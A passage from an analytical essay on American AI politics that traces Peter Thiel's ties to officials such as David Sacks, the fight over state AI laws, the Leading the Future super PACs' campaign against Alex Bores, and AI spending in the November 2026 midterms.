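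This is the closest any of the three officials has come in public to Thiel's argument, but it is poor evidence that Kratsios took the argument from him. American conservatives have resisted United Nations authority for decades, on issues from the sea bed to small arms, so a Republican official could reject it for AI without Thiel's influence. Kratsios is not reported to have credited Thiel or mentioned the Antichrist. He may have absorbed Thiel's outlook while working for him, or Thiel may have hired him because they already agreed.

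### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks has known Thiel longest. They worked together on *The Stanford Review* and at PayPal, and in 1995 they published *The Diversity Myth*, a book attacking multiculturalism at Stanford. Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024.

In November 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not spontaneous. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured it with "propaganda money" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traced much of their funding to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and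 put the total at more than $1 billion.

This resembles Thiel's remarks about "programmed" staff at OpenAI in 2023 and "brainwashed" AI workers in 2026. The two friends may well have discussed it, but either could have influenced the other. Sacks's version leaves out the danger of a world state. Sacks has said in interviews that he fears an "Orwellian" AI, which a government could use to distort information and control people, more than a machine that rebels. Thiel shares this fear, as do civil liberties groups that dislike both men.

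As evidence, Sacks cited an opinion poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But in the same poll the figure was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, where the donors on Weiss-Blatt's list have presumably paid for far less campaigning. People in rich democracies seem to distrust AI whether or not effective altruists fund campaigns there. The Chinese figure also comes from a country whose government controls the press and promotes AI.

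An Open Philanthropy spokesman told Roytburg that most of the organisation's work assumes that science and technology have greatly improved people's lives, and that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks so that people can enjoy the benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied more sharply that most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the subjects the billionaires fund. He added that if AI might cause human extinction, "the fact that some wealthy people agree" is no argument against taking the risk seriously.

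Adelstein's first reply answers Sacks well, because an effective propaganda campaign would not have left the public worried about something else. It does not answer Weiss-Blatt's narrower claim that the movement is "top down". Groups that share a few donors are less independent than their number suggests, though this is also true of the industry's groups. The billion dollars covers technical research as well as advocacy, so it does not measure what anyone spent on persuading the public.

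### The fight over state laws

Most American AI legislation has come from the states, because Congress has passed very little. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz of Texas took up the idea in the Senate, which voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, led the effort against the ban. Republicans tried again later that year to attach a similar measure to the defence bill, but failed.

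Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a group of federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. "We have to be unified. China is unified," he said at the signing. An article reposted by The Greek Courier (2026) describes the order's main author, evidently Sacks, as an ally of Musk and Thiel. It overstates the order's power by saying that it bars most state regulation, since a president cannot repeal a state's law by decree. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* notes that the order defied voters in Republican as well as Democratic states, "from California to South Dakota".

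Thiel has social ties to several of these people. Lehmann, drawing on documents that *Wired* obtained, identifies Cruz as a member of Dialog, a private society that Thiel helped found and that has held off-the-record retreats since 2006. Cruz's membership warrants scrutiny, but no published evidence connects the ban to a conversation there. Cruz had long opposed technology regulation, and AI companies were openly lobbying against it.

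The policy also fits Thiel's philosophy poorly. He fears rules that nobody can escape, and a company can escape a state's law more easily than a federal one. Someone who wanted governments to compete for businesses and residents might prefer fifty sets of AI laws to one national set. The usual argument for national rules is the practical one that complying with fifty sets is expensive, which has little to do with world government.

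### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

The AI industry set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, to prepare for the 2026 elections. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in pledges, and it wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules that overrides the states'. Fortune (2025) reported at the launch that the group would align with Sacks's position and support candidates from both parties.

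None of the published lists of its main donors includes Thiel. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the lead committee had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna had together given $25 million, and the company Perplexity had given $100,000. All other donors had given about $440,000 combined, so any gift from Thiel to that committee by then must have been small. He could have given later, or to the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed.

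Thiel's associate Joe Lonsdale was among the network's main donors in 2025, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. Lonsdale co-founded Palantir and has defended the Antichrist lectures. He is the clearest link between the people who take Thiel's theory seriously and the money spent against AI regulation, but he gave only a small share of that money. Andreessen and Horowitz run a rival investment firm and had reached their own views about existential risk.

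The network chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, worked at Palantir from 2014 to 2019 and says he left over its contract with ICE. He sponsored the RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing severe harm and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. When Bores ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Newsday (2026) reported his complaint that the spending would frighten other lawmakers away from regulating AI.

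Some of the advertisements attacked Bores for Palantir's work with ICE, although a Palantir founder was helping to pay for them. The advertisers evidently expected Democratic voters to object more to Palantir than to the RAISE Act. At first the attacks helped him. Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had not been close to leading the field until the industry made him famous.

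Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026, and the result is hard to interpret. Public First, a network funded largely by Anthropic, had spent about $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what the industry spent against him. Lasher had the backing of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of a super PAC that spent $10 million with Michael Bloomberg's support, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so although the industry defeated the man it had singled out, the district still chose a Democrat who wanted AI regulated. Axios doubted in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the result would scare other candidates away from the issue.

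### Conservatives who want AI regulated

Many Republicans want more regulation of AI, which suggests that Thiel's view of such regulation as a step towards tyranny has not taken hold on the American right. In October 2025, Steve Bannon signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. That is close to Yudkowsky's position. According to *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026), the backlash against AI had brought Bannon together with Sanders, the best-known socialist in the Senate, by September 2026.

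Republicans in office have moved the same way. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri co-sponsored a bill that would make companies submit their most advanced systems to the government for testing before release. In Utah, Doug Fiefia sponsored a state AI bill that the White House opposed, but he still won his Republican primary in June 2026. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for technology, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that escape control. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported this in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, in the same week that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence.

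These conservatives share some of Thiel's fears. They distrust global institutions, and many of them are religious. But they see the AI companies as the ones seeking unchecked power. Thiel presents a choice between national freedom and world government, while they expect the American government to restrain its own companies through regulation, which is a third option.

### The midterms of November 2026

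The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November. AI campaign groups had spent more than $70 million on the election. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $44.4 million from safety groups seeking stronger rules and $27.9 million from pro-industry super PACs.

Leading the Future entered three close races in the general election and lost them all. The most expensive was the South Carolina Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts the cost at $4.8 million. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat Graham, had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

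Safety groups celebrated. Public First's candidates included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety law and won a seat in San Francisco. All the candidates targeted by two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, lost. The two groups' combined score of 11 out of 11 counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both opposed him.

Gage warns that the Democratic wave makes it hard to isolate the effect of the money, and her figures support this. Public First's Democrats won, but four of the five Republicans she names lost. In a Florida district where the industry backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, the Democrat won. A candidate's party predicted the outcome much better than the source of the advertising did. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance also helped to unseat, although a wave in favour of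 his own party should have protected him.

Observers disagree about how much AI mattered. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits the Democrats' success to voters' anxiety about technology. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. People often tell pollsters that an issue was important when they would have voted the same way without it, so Hashim may be right even if the poll is accurate.

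These voters did not necessarily share Yudkowsky's fears either. They may have objected to higher electricity bills or a spoiled view, and some may never have heard of superintelligence. The result supports Thiel's observation in Nashville that AI was unpopular and that Democrats could gain from opposing it. It fits less well with the idea that a small group of rich effective altruists is behind the opposition.

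Safety advocates still have to account for their own donors. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Gage, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic's executives and employees gave much of the money one of the network's super PACs raised in the spring. Vance's warning in Paris about large companies that ask for regulation could apply to Anthropic, so legislators should read its proposals as closely as Leading the Future's.

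Hashim now expects Congress to pass a bill early in 2027 requiring companies to test their most powerful models and get approval for them. Republicans may help pass it. Two days after the election, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer argued in the Washington Examiner that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should legislate before 2028 (*Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). Trump would still have to sign the bill, and Vice President Vance could advise him against it. The law would apply only in the United States, and a later Congress could repeal it.
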